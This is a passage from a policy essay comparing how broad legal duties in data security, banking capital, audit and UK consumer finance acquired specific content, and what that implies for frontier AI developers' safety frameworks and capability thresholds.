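The FTC had more power over financial companies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required it to set standards for protecting customers' records, and it issued the Safeguards Rule in 2002, which took effect in 2003. The rule covers financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage brokers, lenders and tax preparers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *GLBA Safeguards Rule Updated to Impose New Data Security Requirements* (2021). It mainly required them to create and maintain an information security programme, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *The Federal Trade Commission's Updated Safeguards Rule* (2021). Companies decided what to put in the programme, apart from a few required elements such as assessing risks and overseeing suppliers.

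The rewritten rule, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), has much more detail on subjects such as access controls, authentication and encryption.

| Subject | 2002 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Not required by name | Customer information in storage and in transit over external networks |
| Logging in | No method named | Multi-factor authentication for anyone using an information system |
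| Testing | "Regularly" test or monitor key safeguards | Continuous monitoring, or a simulated attack every year and a scan for weaknesses every six months |
| Person in charge | One or more employees to coordinate | One "Qualified Individual" |
| Report to the board | None required | In writing, at least once a year |

The 2021 rule still allows for judgment. If encryption is not feasible, the Qualified Individual may approve another effective control. The same person may also approve a substitute for multi-factor authentication, but only in writing and only if it is at least roughly as secure. This is a useful way to write a rule when circumstances vary, because most companies know what to do and a company that does something else has to name the person who decided it.

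The rewrite was slow. The FTC first asked for comments on the old rule in September 2016 and proposed a new version in April 2019. It held a workshop in 2020 (Mondaq, *Federal Trade Commission Publishes Final Updated Safeguards Rule*) and published the final text in December 2021 after a 3–2 vote. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, companies then had a year to comply with many of the new provisions, including those on the Qualified Individual and written risk assessments. The FTC later postponed that deadline to June 2023. The specific rule came nineteen years after the general one, and companies did not have to meet all its requirements until nearly seven years after the first request for comments.

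The FTC presented the rewrite as a response to widespread data breaches. The best known, at the credit bureau Equifax, exposed the data of about 147 million people. That breach may have added urgency, but it did not start the process, because Equifax disclosed it in September 2017, a year after the FTC had begun its review. Much of the wording came from a cybersecurity regulation that New York's financial regulator had adopted in 2017, which included requirements for encryption, multi-factor authentication and annual testing. The two commissioners who voted against the FTC's version objected that it gave up the old rule's flexibility without good evidence that the new requirements would protect consumers better.

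The FTC has since added a duty that is easier to quantify. Since May 2024, companies under the rule have had to notify the agency within 30 days of discovering a breach of unencrypted data that affects 500 or more consumers.

### "Appropriate" measures in Europe

European data protection law has required "appropriate" security since a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word. Under Article 32, organisations must provide a level of security that suits the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of their data processing, and the likelihood and severity of possible harm to people. The article lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing, but only "as appropriate", so an organisation may decide against encryption if it can defend the decision.

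Regulators have filled in some of the detail with guidance. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification*. The guidelines describe eighteen typical incidents, from ransomware to post sent to the wrong person, and suggest measures to prevent each one or limit its effects. They are not binding, but a company that has ignored an obvious suggestion will find its choice harder to defend.

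Penalties have clarified what the word requires, as complaints did in the United States. In October 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined British Airways £20 million. Attackers had entered its network with a supplier's login details and gone undetected for more than two months, potentially exposing the data of about 430,000 people. The ICO listed measures the airline could have used, including multi-factor authentication, tighter limits on access and more rigorous testing. It found that none would have been excessively costly and that some were available in software British Airways already had.

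Two weeks later the ICO fined Marriott £18.4 million. Attackers had broken into the systems of the hotel group Starwood in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, and nobody noticed the attackers until 2018. The ICO faulted Marriott for poor monitoring of databases and accounts with high-level access, and for encrypting too little data.

In 2019 the ICO had proposed much larger fines, £183 million for British Airways and £99 million for Marriott. The pandemic accounts for only £4 million of each reduction. Most of the rest came after the companies argued against the proposed fines. The ICO could show fairly easily that their security was inadequate, but the law gave little guidance on how large the fines should be, and the companies gained most on that question.

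In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inappropriate. The case, C-340/21, arose after hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. One of those people sued, saying she feared that someone would misuse her data. The court held that national courts must examine the security measures themselves and compare them with the risks. But in a claim for damages, the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. It also cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the harm, and a person's fear of misuse can count as damage.

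In the Eleventh Circuit's hypothetical, two equally qualified experts disagree, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The FTC would lose because it has to prove that the company violated the order, whereas in a European damages claim the company would lose because it has to prove that its security was appropriate. "Appropriate" is no more exact than "reasonable", but the European rule is riskier for a company that cannot justify its choices.

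Recent cases have continued to define "appropriate" security through particular failures. In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. A security alert went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the affected device. The ICO used Capita's own one-hour response target as evidence against it. In January 2026 France's regulator fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million, partly because their authentication for staff logging in remotely was too weak. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including extending the deadline for reporting breaches to regulators from 72 hours to 96, but it did not propose a definition of "appropriate".

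### Whether specific meant effective

Companies can follow longer lists of security requirements without keeping data any safer. Smith defends one part of the FTC's new orders, the greater role for boards and senior managers, by citing research that found companies with an IT executive in top management were about 35% less likely to report a breach. This is weak evidence for the orders because companies that promote such an executive may already take security more seriously, and the figure covers only breaches that companies reported. Smith gives no figures for breaches at companies under FTC orders, before or after the change.

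Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan give a more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed a small group of chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers described their work in terms of customers' trust and expectations rather than ticking off legal requirements, and they tried to get privacy considered while products were still being designed. Several credited the vagueness of the FTC's powers. They could not tell exactly what the agency would call unfair next, so they had to follow changing expectations, and the threat of an investigation helped them win arguments inside their companies. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about breaches also helped. On this account, a complete list of duties could have made privacy officers less ambitious and easier to overrule.

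Employment law followed a much less encouraging pattern. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it in detail. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as legally required. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped decide what the law required of them.

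Edelman called such structures symbolic. Symbolic compliance means having policies, offices and paperwork that look like obedience to a duty but don't change the conduct the duty was meant to change. It doesn't require bad faith, since a grievance procedure may begin as an honest attempt to deal with complaints and end up mainly as something to show a judge.

Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing was happening to privacy. Vague duties leave compliance staff, outside lawyers and software vendors to decide what the law means in practice. These people tend to produce documents such as policies, training records and impact assessments, which regulators may then accept as compliance.

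Facebook's case shows that a company could have a privacy programme, an assessor and a favourable report while the conduct that worried the FTC continued. Solove and Hartzog list Facebook among the companies that agreed with the FTC to run a comprehensive privacy programme under independent assessment. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme and reported that its controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating its order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

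Bamberger and Mulligan may be right about the people they studied, and so may Waldman. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leaders in the field, who are likely to be more committed than most and were describing their own work. In earlier research, Waldman interviewed engineers and others further from the privacy office, many of whom said privacy played little part in their designs. None of these studies measured whether people's data were safer, but they do suggest checking whether a privacy officer can delay a product and whether anyone outside the company examines the product as well as the paperwork.

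Detailed duties can become symbolic too. The Eleventh Circuit noted that LabMD had firewalls, training, network monitoring, antivirus software and security inspections, and LabMD's policy forbade programs like LimeWire. Yet LimeWire stayed on the billing manager's computer for about three years. A reviewer could have ticked every item on a checklist and missed the problem, but would have found it by looking at the computer. This is why it matters that the FTC's newer orders make assessors do their own sampling.

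### Sequence and time

In American data security, the broad duty came first, and most of the specific content followed once the measures were ordinary practice. This order let the FTC act against flagrant carelessness for years before anyone could have written a good detailed rule, but it also delayed specific requirements. New York had a workable regulation on encryption and authentication by 2017, yet companies under the Safeguards Rule did not have to meet the FTC's version until 2023.

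The process also needed frequent failures to learn from, and data breaches are frequent and mostly small. Even so, ten years passed between the security firm's download of LabMD's file and the appeals court's ruling on the order against LabMD. A field with few incidents, or with incidents too serious to learn from in this way, would need another source of specific requirements, such as tests, near misses or rules borrowed from another regulator.

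Agreement among specialists seems to have mattered more than the choice between rules and broad duties. The FTC could rewrite its orders within about a year of losing in court because it already had a list of measures that few engineers disputed. More than fifteen years of cases had produced no such list for the use of personal data, where people disagreed about the aim itself.

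## How broad duties in finance got numbers and tests

Unlike the FTC in data security, financial regulators had to define terms that experts disputed, such as "adequate" capital for a bank or fair treatment of a customer. They produced ratios, audit procedures and lists of outcomes, and later had to loosen, fix or partly replace each of them.

### "Adequate" capital as a matter of judgement

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. A bank with 100 in loans and 92 in deposits and other debts has 8 of capital, so it can lose up to 8 and stay solvent. American supervisors long decided case by case how much capital a bank needed. They wanted a standard measure but feared that none would capture all the risks, according to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Capital Standards* (2024).

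Tufts and Moloney (2022), in *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy*, trace how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has judged whether banks hold enough capital. In 1864 Congress set minimum capital in dollars, based on the size of a bank's town. In later decades the OCC used capital ratios mainly to choose which banks to examine more closely. In 1962 the Comptroller, James Saxon, gave ratios less weight than eight factors, including the quality of management and the "quality and character of ownership". In 1973 the OCC still instructed examiners in its manual that ratios alone "are not conclusive".

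This approach came under pressure when two large banks failed, United States National Bank of San Diego in 1973 and Franklin National in 1974. At the end of 1974, national banks with at least $5 billion in assets had capital equal to only 3.89% of those assets, compared with 6.47% for smaller national banks. In January 1976, *The Washington Post* revealed that the OCC had put Citibank and Chase Manhattan on a secret list of problem banks.

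### A court asks why 5.28% is too little

In 1981 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ordered the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to raise its capital from 5.28% of its assets to 7%. The OCC had no rule requiring 7% and relied on its general power to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside the capital requirement in *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1983).

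The OCC's expert had based the 7% partly on a growth forecast of 21% a year, although the examiner who knew the bank expected 10 to 15%. The expert had also shown that Bellaire ranked near the bottom of banks of its size. The majority replied that every bank in the group might be safe, so a low rank was at most a reason to investigate. The OCC's own examiner had given Bellaire top marks for assets, earnings and liquidity, and the average ratio for all banks, which the Comptroller considered acceptable, was only 5.45%.

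Judge Tate dissented on this point. He thought that common practice among similar banks was fair evidence of prudence, and that once the OCC had shown 5.28% to be too low, it should not also have to prove that 7% was better than 6.8%. Capital exists to cover unexpected losses, and in response to the bank's good earnings, Tate cited the Comptroller's point that an imprudent manager can do as well as a prudent one for years by luck.

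Both opinions apply easily to frontier AI. If a regulator called a developer's safeguards inadequate because rivals have stronger ones, it would have to explain, as the majority demanded, why anyone needs the stronger ones. A developer who pointed to a clean record would face the Comptroller's reply that the record may reflect luck. That reply is more persuasive when the feared loss is rarer and larger.

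Congress responded within the year with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required the banking agencies to make banks keep "adequate capital" by setting minimum levels. The Act left the agencies to define "adequate". An agency could set a level for an individual bank "in its discretion", and could treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself. American Banker's *Capital Directives* describes the statute as designed to overrule *Bellaire*, and reports that the same court later held an agency's capital directives to be final and unreviewable. The Latin American debt crisis was another motive, according to Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

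The OCC's first general capital minimums took effect in April 1985. They were 5.5% for the better forms of capital and 6% in total. Both were below the 7% the OCC had demanded from Bellaire, though it measured capital somewhat differently in that case.

### Eight per cent of what?

A flat ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so a bank can take more risk without holding more capital. American, British and Japanese regulators agreed on a way to adjust for risk and took it to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of bank supervisors from the main financial centres. The result was the 1988 accord known as Basel I. The Committee's decisions are not legally binding, so each country has to write them into its own rules.

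Basel I required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their *risk-weighted* assets. To find the requirement for one asset, a bank multiplied the asset's amount by a weight and then by 8%. Tufts and Moloney give the main American weights in the second part of their history.

| An asset of 100 | Weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury securities | 0% | 0 |
| General bonds of states and municipalities | 20% | 1.60 |
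| Most home mortgages | 50% | 4 |
| Corporate loan | 100% | 8 |

A bank with $8 of capital could therefore make $100 of corporate loans or $200 of mortgages. Regulators could halve the capital required for a type of loan by cutting its risk weight from 100% to 50%, without changing the 8% ratio, so disputes shifted to the weights. In the first decade, regulators issued many modifications and interpretations, for example on swaps and on loans that a bank had sold while keeping some of the risk.

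In 1939, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) declined to treat different types of asset differently because it thought this would encourage banks to buy whichever type supervisors favoured.

Frontier safety frameworks have a similar weak point. A company can leave a capability threshold unchanged but change the test for whether a model has reached it. Anyone checking a framework needs to follow the test as closely as the threshold.

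### Banks measure their own risk

From 1996, banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading. The usual measure was value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors had to approve the model and required banks to multiply the result by at least 3, or by more if the model had deficiencies. Banks also had to compare the model's predictions with actual results every day, as the Bundesbank's *Market risk* explains.

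Basel II extended this approach to loans in 2004. A bank with approval could estimate how likely a borrower was to default, how much it would lose if that happened, how much the borrower would owe at the time and how long the loan had to run. A formula turned the four estimates into a capital requirement. There was a good case for this, since a bank knows far more about its borrowers than a table with four weights can show. But it also meant that a bank could lower its own capital requirement by estimating lower risk.

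American regulators published their version of Basel II in December 2007 and required it only of the largest banks. The models could not reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets below 95% of the older calculation in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. The financial crisis came before this transition was over. Basel II's loan models were not yet setting any American bank's minimum capital in 2008, so they cannot be blamed for the bank failures there that year, but models of trading risk had been in use for a decade. The crisis badly damaged regulators' confidence in both kinds of model.

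### The same portfolio, three times the capital

In 2013 the Basel Committee published three tests of how consistently banks measured risk. For the first, described in its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, the Committee gave 15 banks the same hypothetical trades. About a quarter of the variation in their results came from differences in the multipliers that supervisors applied and typically did not disclose.

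The second, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), covered loans at 32 banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For outlying banks, that disagreement could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. With the same loans and the same 10 of capital, a bank reports 10% if it calculates risk-weighted assets of 100, 12% if it calculates 83, and 8% if it calculates 125.

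For the third test, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 banks in nine jurisdictions ran their models on a larger and more realistic set of trades. For the broadest portfolio, which combined simple and complex products, the capital requirements implied by the models ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean. For a portfolio of simpler trades, the range was narrower, from €8.6 million to €18.5 million.

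To find the cause, the Committee then recalculated the results as if every supervisor had used a multiplier of 3, but the highest and lowest figures for the broadest portfolio did not change. It also adjusted the value-at-risk figures so that all banks used the same length of data and the same method in two other steps, which removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the profit and loss histories that the banks had calculated for identical trades.

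The test used hypothetical portfolios and a small group of banks, so it showed how far results could differ, not how far they did in practice. The Committee did not try to say which bank was right, and it wanted some variety because banks that all used the same model could make the financial system less stable. But even with approved models and years of market prices, the highest result was three times the lowest. AI evaluators have much less to work with, so two developers who each report that a model is below a threshold may not have measured the same thing. The obvious remedy is to copy the test by giving several evaluators the same model.

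The one hopeful result was that a newer type of model, which estimates losses from defaults and downgrades, showed less variation than in the first test. The Committee thought industry practice might have matured.

### Repairs after 2008, and the position in 2026

Basel III kept the 8% minimum and added other requirements. Banks now needed common equity, the form of capital that absorbs losses most reliably, equal to at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The American version also limited dividends and bonuses at banks that didn't hold a buffer of another 2.5 percentage points, because some banks had kept paying both as they weakened in the crisis.

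Another addition was the leverage ratio, a simple measure that ignores the risk weights and applies alongside the risk-weighted requirement. Suppose a large bank has 100 of assets with an average risk weight of 20%. A requirement of 6% of risk-weighted assets comes to only 1.20 of capital, but the leverage ratio requires at least 3% of the full 100, so the bank needs at least 3, whatever risk weights its models produce.

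The largest American banks also face a yearly stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much each would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set that bank's capital buffer. In 2021–22 JPMorgan Chase needed common equity of 11.2%: the basic 4.5%, 3.2 points from the stress test and 3.5 points for its importance to the financial system. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to invite comments on the test's models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks will find the test easier to predict, which makes it fairer but also easier to prepare for. Anyone who publishes the details of an AI safety test faces the same trade-off.

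The OCC's capital rule grew from eight pages in 1985 to 232 by 2021. Under a 2018 law, banks with simple businesses and under $10 billion in assets can skip the risk weights if their capital exceeds 9% of their assets. By the end of 2021, 1,749 banks had chosen to, more than a third of the total. Tufts and Moloney, who work for the OCC, conclude that on-site examination by skilled people still matters most. Working for an agency that employs many examiners may have influenced their view, but the tests of 2013 support it, since the Committee had to visit six of the banks to understand their answers.

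The last part of Basel III was still unfinished in the United States in early December 2026. Regulators proposed a demanding version in 2023 and withdrew it in March 2026 in favour of a milder one. The new version would lower capital requirements by about 5%, while the earlier one might have raised them by 20%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The largest banks would also make one calculation instead of two parallel ones. The Federal Reserve scheduled its final vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Other countries' rules differ in detail, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* finds "material divergence" between national versions.

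The requirement was relaxed even though it had exact numbers, but the numbers let people see roughly how large the change was. That is rarely possible when a company replaces one adjective with another.

### Internal control under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report every year on whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and its outside auditor to give an opinion too. Internal control means the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as not letting the person who approves a payment also record it. The Act calls for an "adequate" control structure but does not define "adequate".

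The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also left the definition to others. In 2003 it told managers to use a suitable, recognised framework and named one that would qualify. COSO, a private committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, had published that framework in 1992. It divides internal control into five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. A company can satisfy these in many ways, so the framework gave managers and auditors a common vocabulary more than a set of tests.

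The tests came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act had created to regulate auditors. Its Auditing Standard No. 2, issued in 2004, required auditors to trace important transactions through a company's systems and to do much of the testing of controls themselves. They also had to report any "material weakness", meaning a flaw that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a significant error in the accounts. Auditors had strong reasons to test too much, because they had just watched the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapse over its work for Enron and now faced inspections by the PCAOB.

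The SEC had predicted that managers' part of the work would cost each company about $91,000 a year. In 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies, which reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey included auditors' fees and covered companies with average revenue of $5 billion, but the SEC's prediction was plainly far too low.

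In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with a looser one, Auditing Standard No. 5. It required auditors to focus on the largest risks to the accounts and let them rely more on others' work. They no longer had to give a separate opinion on how management carried out its assessment. An SEC staff study in 2009 found that the average cost of complying had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's part of section 404.

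The new standard also changed the definition of a material weakness, from "more than a remote likelihood" of a significant error to a "reasonable possibility" of one. Under the accounting rules that both standards cited, the two phrases covered the same range of probabilities. The PCAOB changed the wording because some auditors had been reading the old phrase too strictly. This matters when comparing two versions of a safety policy, because a new phrase can change what staff do without changing the formal threshold, or the reverse.

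Section 404 also shows how narrow a well-specified duty can be. Lehman Brothers reported effective internal control for its 2007 financial year, and its auditor agreed, less than a year before the bank collapsed. The duty concerns whether a company's accounts are reliable, and a company can keep reliable accounts while running its business recklessly. Similarly, an auditor's confirmation that an AI developer followed its own framework would not establish whether the framework was any good.

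### Treating customers fairly

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated firms through broad principles and a large book of detailed rules. One principle, in force from 2001, required firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and "treat them fairly". From the mid-2000s the FSA wanted to rely more on principles and less on rules. In 2006 it published six outcomes that it expected fair treatment to produce, such as products that perform as firms have led customers to expect.

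In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black argues that a principle gets its meaning through continuing conversations among regulators, firms and their advisers, who gradually come to share an understanding of it. Principles are supposed to leave firms free to find their own methods, but firms that fear punishment may all choose the same safe one. The regulator has to enforce a principle for anyone to take it seriously, but if it enforces too much or too unpredictably, firms will demand detailed rules. Principles-based regulation can build trust between firms and the regulator, but it also needs that trust to work.

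Payment protection insurance severely tested that trust. Banks sold it alongside loans, mortgages and credit cards to cover the repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many customers did not realise it was optional, and others bought policies they could never have claimed on, for instance because they were self-employed. The FSA had detailed rules for insurance sales from 2005, and it began fining firms the next year.

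In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle complaints about past sales. It listed common failings, many of which it tied to the broad principles. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court. It argued that customers could not sue over a breach of the principles, so firms could not owe them compensation for one. It also argued that the FSA could not use a principle to demand more than its detailed rules on the same subject required.

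The High Court rejected both arguments in April 2011. Mr Justice Ouseley called the principles the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA added specific rules. The rules applied the principles to particular situations but did not replace them, so a firm could follow every rule about selling insurance and still treat its customers unfairly.

The banks' complaint about hindsight was reasonable, because they had built their sales processes around detailed rules and now had to pay for something those rules did not mention. But the FSA had always said that the principles applied in their own right, and it is hard to believe that a bank needed a rule against selling people insurance they could not use. The banks did not appeal. From January 2011 to the end of 2019, firms paid customers more than £38 billion. Part of that followed from a 2014 Supreme Court decision about a customer who was never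 told that commission made up 71.8% of the price of her policy. The insurance rules had not required anyone to tell her, but the court still found her relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law.

The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, rewrote the duty in 2023. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The regulator specifies outcomes for products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. "Good" and "fair value" are as open to interpretation as "fairly" was. The bigger change is that a firm must now collect evidence of what happens to its customers, and its board must review it every year. The regulator has since begun looking for older detailed rules that it can drop because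 the Duty covers the same matters.

The 2011 ruling matters for AI law because it shows what a broad duty can do once detailed rules exist. California's SB 53 contains no general duty to keep risks low, so a court would have little to fall back on if a developer's framework omitted something important. The EU's AI Act does contain a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which could work much as the fairness principle did.

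### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

Trading models became testable because they produce a result every day. Losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk estimate on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If the days are independent, a sound model would produce ten or more such losses by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand, so a supervisor who sees ten can be fairly sure that something is wrong. AI developers have data like this for some safeguards, since people constantly try to get past misuse filters, but they have none for the catastrophes that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Banks disagreed most where they had the least data. In the Basel Committee's test of loans, the widest variation was in lending to governments, which seldom default.

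The large number of firms also helped. American supervisors examine thousands of banks a year, as the Mercatus Center notes, so they can see what is normal and which practices tend to come before a failure. Only twelve of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published full frameworks by December 2025. That is too few for statistics, though it is practical to look closely at each one.

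Bank examiners can look closely because the law gives them access. They can read loan files and question staff, and they come back regularly. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and evaluate models itself, but it does not set up routine examinations like those of banks. Legislators could close this gap in access whenever they chose, unlike the shortage of data about catastrophes.

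Finance also had repeated failures that the system survived. Between 1985 and 1993, 581 American national banks failed, and regulators could study how much capital the banks had held beforehand. Payment protection insurance also produced millions of complaints. AI's frequent small incidents can likewise show which filters and security measures work, but not how much protection against a pandemic is enough.

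Financial regulators could express most of the harm in money. This common unit let them set one capital ratio, 8%, for thousands of different banks, although they chose the number by negotiation, without scientific evidence that it was correct. Regulators of frontier AI have no such unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon. They could still negotiate a threshold, as the Basel Committee did, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

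## Companies filling in their own terms and copying each other

No regulator had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities when frontier developers began writing them, so the developers wrote their own and borrowed from one another. Many vague terms in frontier AI commitments still get their meaning this way. This is quick and needs no legislation, but it lets companies define the terms of commitments that should restrain them.

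### From one company's policy to "best practice"

METR introduced the idea of policies based on capability thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the same month, the sixteen Seoul signatories promised to write frameworks too.

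In August 2024 METR compared the three policies and listed what they had in common, which gave later companies a rough outline for their own. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Microsoft graded capabilities with the same four words as OpenAI, and Meta used "moderate", "high" and "critical". METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) now gives companies wording to copy as well. It is a template written as if by a fictional developer, with blanks to fill in. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on its own list of common elements, and released it into the public domain. METR warns that the template is not necessarily what it considers a good framework.

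The industry also documents its practice through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on putting frontier frameworks into practice, covering risk thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and assessment by outsiders. The reports describe methods such as automated tests, red-teaming and trials of whether a model helps novices. They are useful for working out what specialists mean by a "state-of-the-art" evaluation, but they mostly describe options, which members can ignore without breaking a commitment.

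California's SB 53 then wrote this practice into law. A large developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards. In the framework it wrote for SB 53 in December 2025, xAI (2025) named two published standards and "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum", giving red-teaming protocols as an example without identifying one. A reader who follows the law's reference to industry practice can therefore end up at an industry body whose reports describe what the companies already do. By June 2026, xAI had removed its reference to the Forum's practices.

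### Terms that converged

The companies agree most on which dangers to look for. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all covered biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. All but Meta and xAI also had thresholds for models that automate AI research. Meta told its testers to take this ability into account when they estimate other dangers, and xAI said it might publish how much of its own code its models write.

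The companies agree less on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 version of its framework, and Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own that September. In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced its two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, with four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI credits the EU's code for this terminology in its footnotes, so this convergence came from a regulator's list at least as much as from companies copying each other.

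All six companies also promise to protect model weights, and a shared scale has made some of these promises easier to compare. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published five security levels, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends levels from this scale at its thresholds, with a higher level for models that could automate AI research than for those that help with cyberattacks. A level specifies which attackers the defences should stop, but doesn't show that they work. xAI claimed in 2025 that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor". In its 2026 framework, xAI promises to document a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it plans for, including state-sponsored ones, but doesn't commit to publishing the document.

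Testing before release is now normal too, but companies still decide what counts as a release. Google DeepMind promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Even if it had not,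 more than doubling the score looks like a material increase in performance.

### The same danger at different heights

Companies that watch for the same danger can respond to it at very different points. The table shows the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons that METR collected in December 2025. Where a company has two thresholds, the table shows the lower one.

| Company | What the model must do | Compared with what |
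|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give a novice "meaningful" help to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Enable a listed scenario, such as small groups with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work | Whether the model "uniquely" enables it |
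| Microsoft | Give "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Not stated |
| Amazon | Enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| xAI | Answer at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | Not applicable |

A model could give a novice meaningful help long before the novice could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, so the same model might reach OpenAI's threshold and stay well below Amazon's. xAI's number measures whether a model tries to answer restricted questions, not how capable it is, so a very knowledgeable model that refuses them would pass while a fairly ignorant one that tries to answer would fail.

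The last column matters more as models spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with a fixed baseline, so a rival's release doesn't move their thresholds. Amazon compares it with what else is publicly available. If that includes other companies' models, each new release by a rival makes Amazon's threshold harder to reach. Meta's word "uniquely" can have the same effect, because a model no longer uniquely enables something once another model enables it too. Such comparisons make sense because a model that adds nothing to what people can already do adds little risk. But two companies using them could each justify its own model by pointing to the other's.

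Thresholds for automated AI research differ just as widely. OpenAI's lower threshold is met when a model helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. Amazon's is met when a model can replace human researchers entirely. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a company would reach OpenAI's threshold much sooner than Amazon's.

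### When to stop, and who decides

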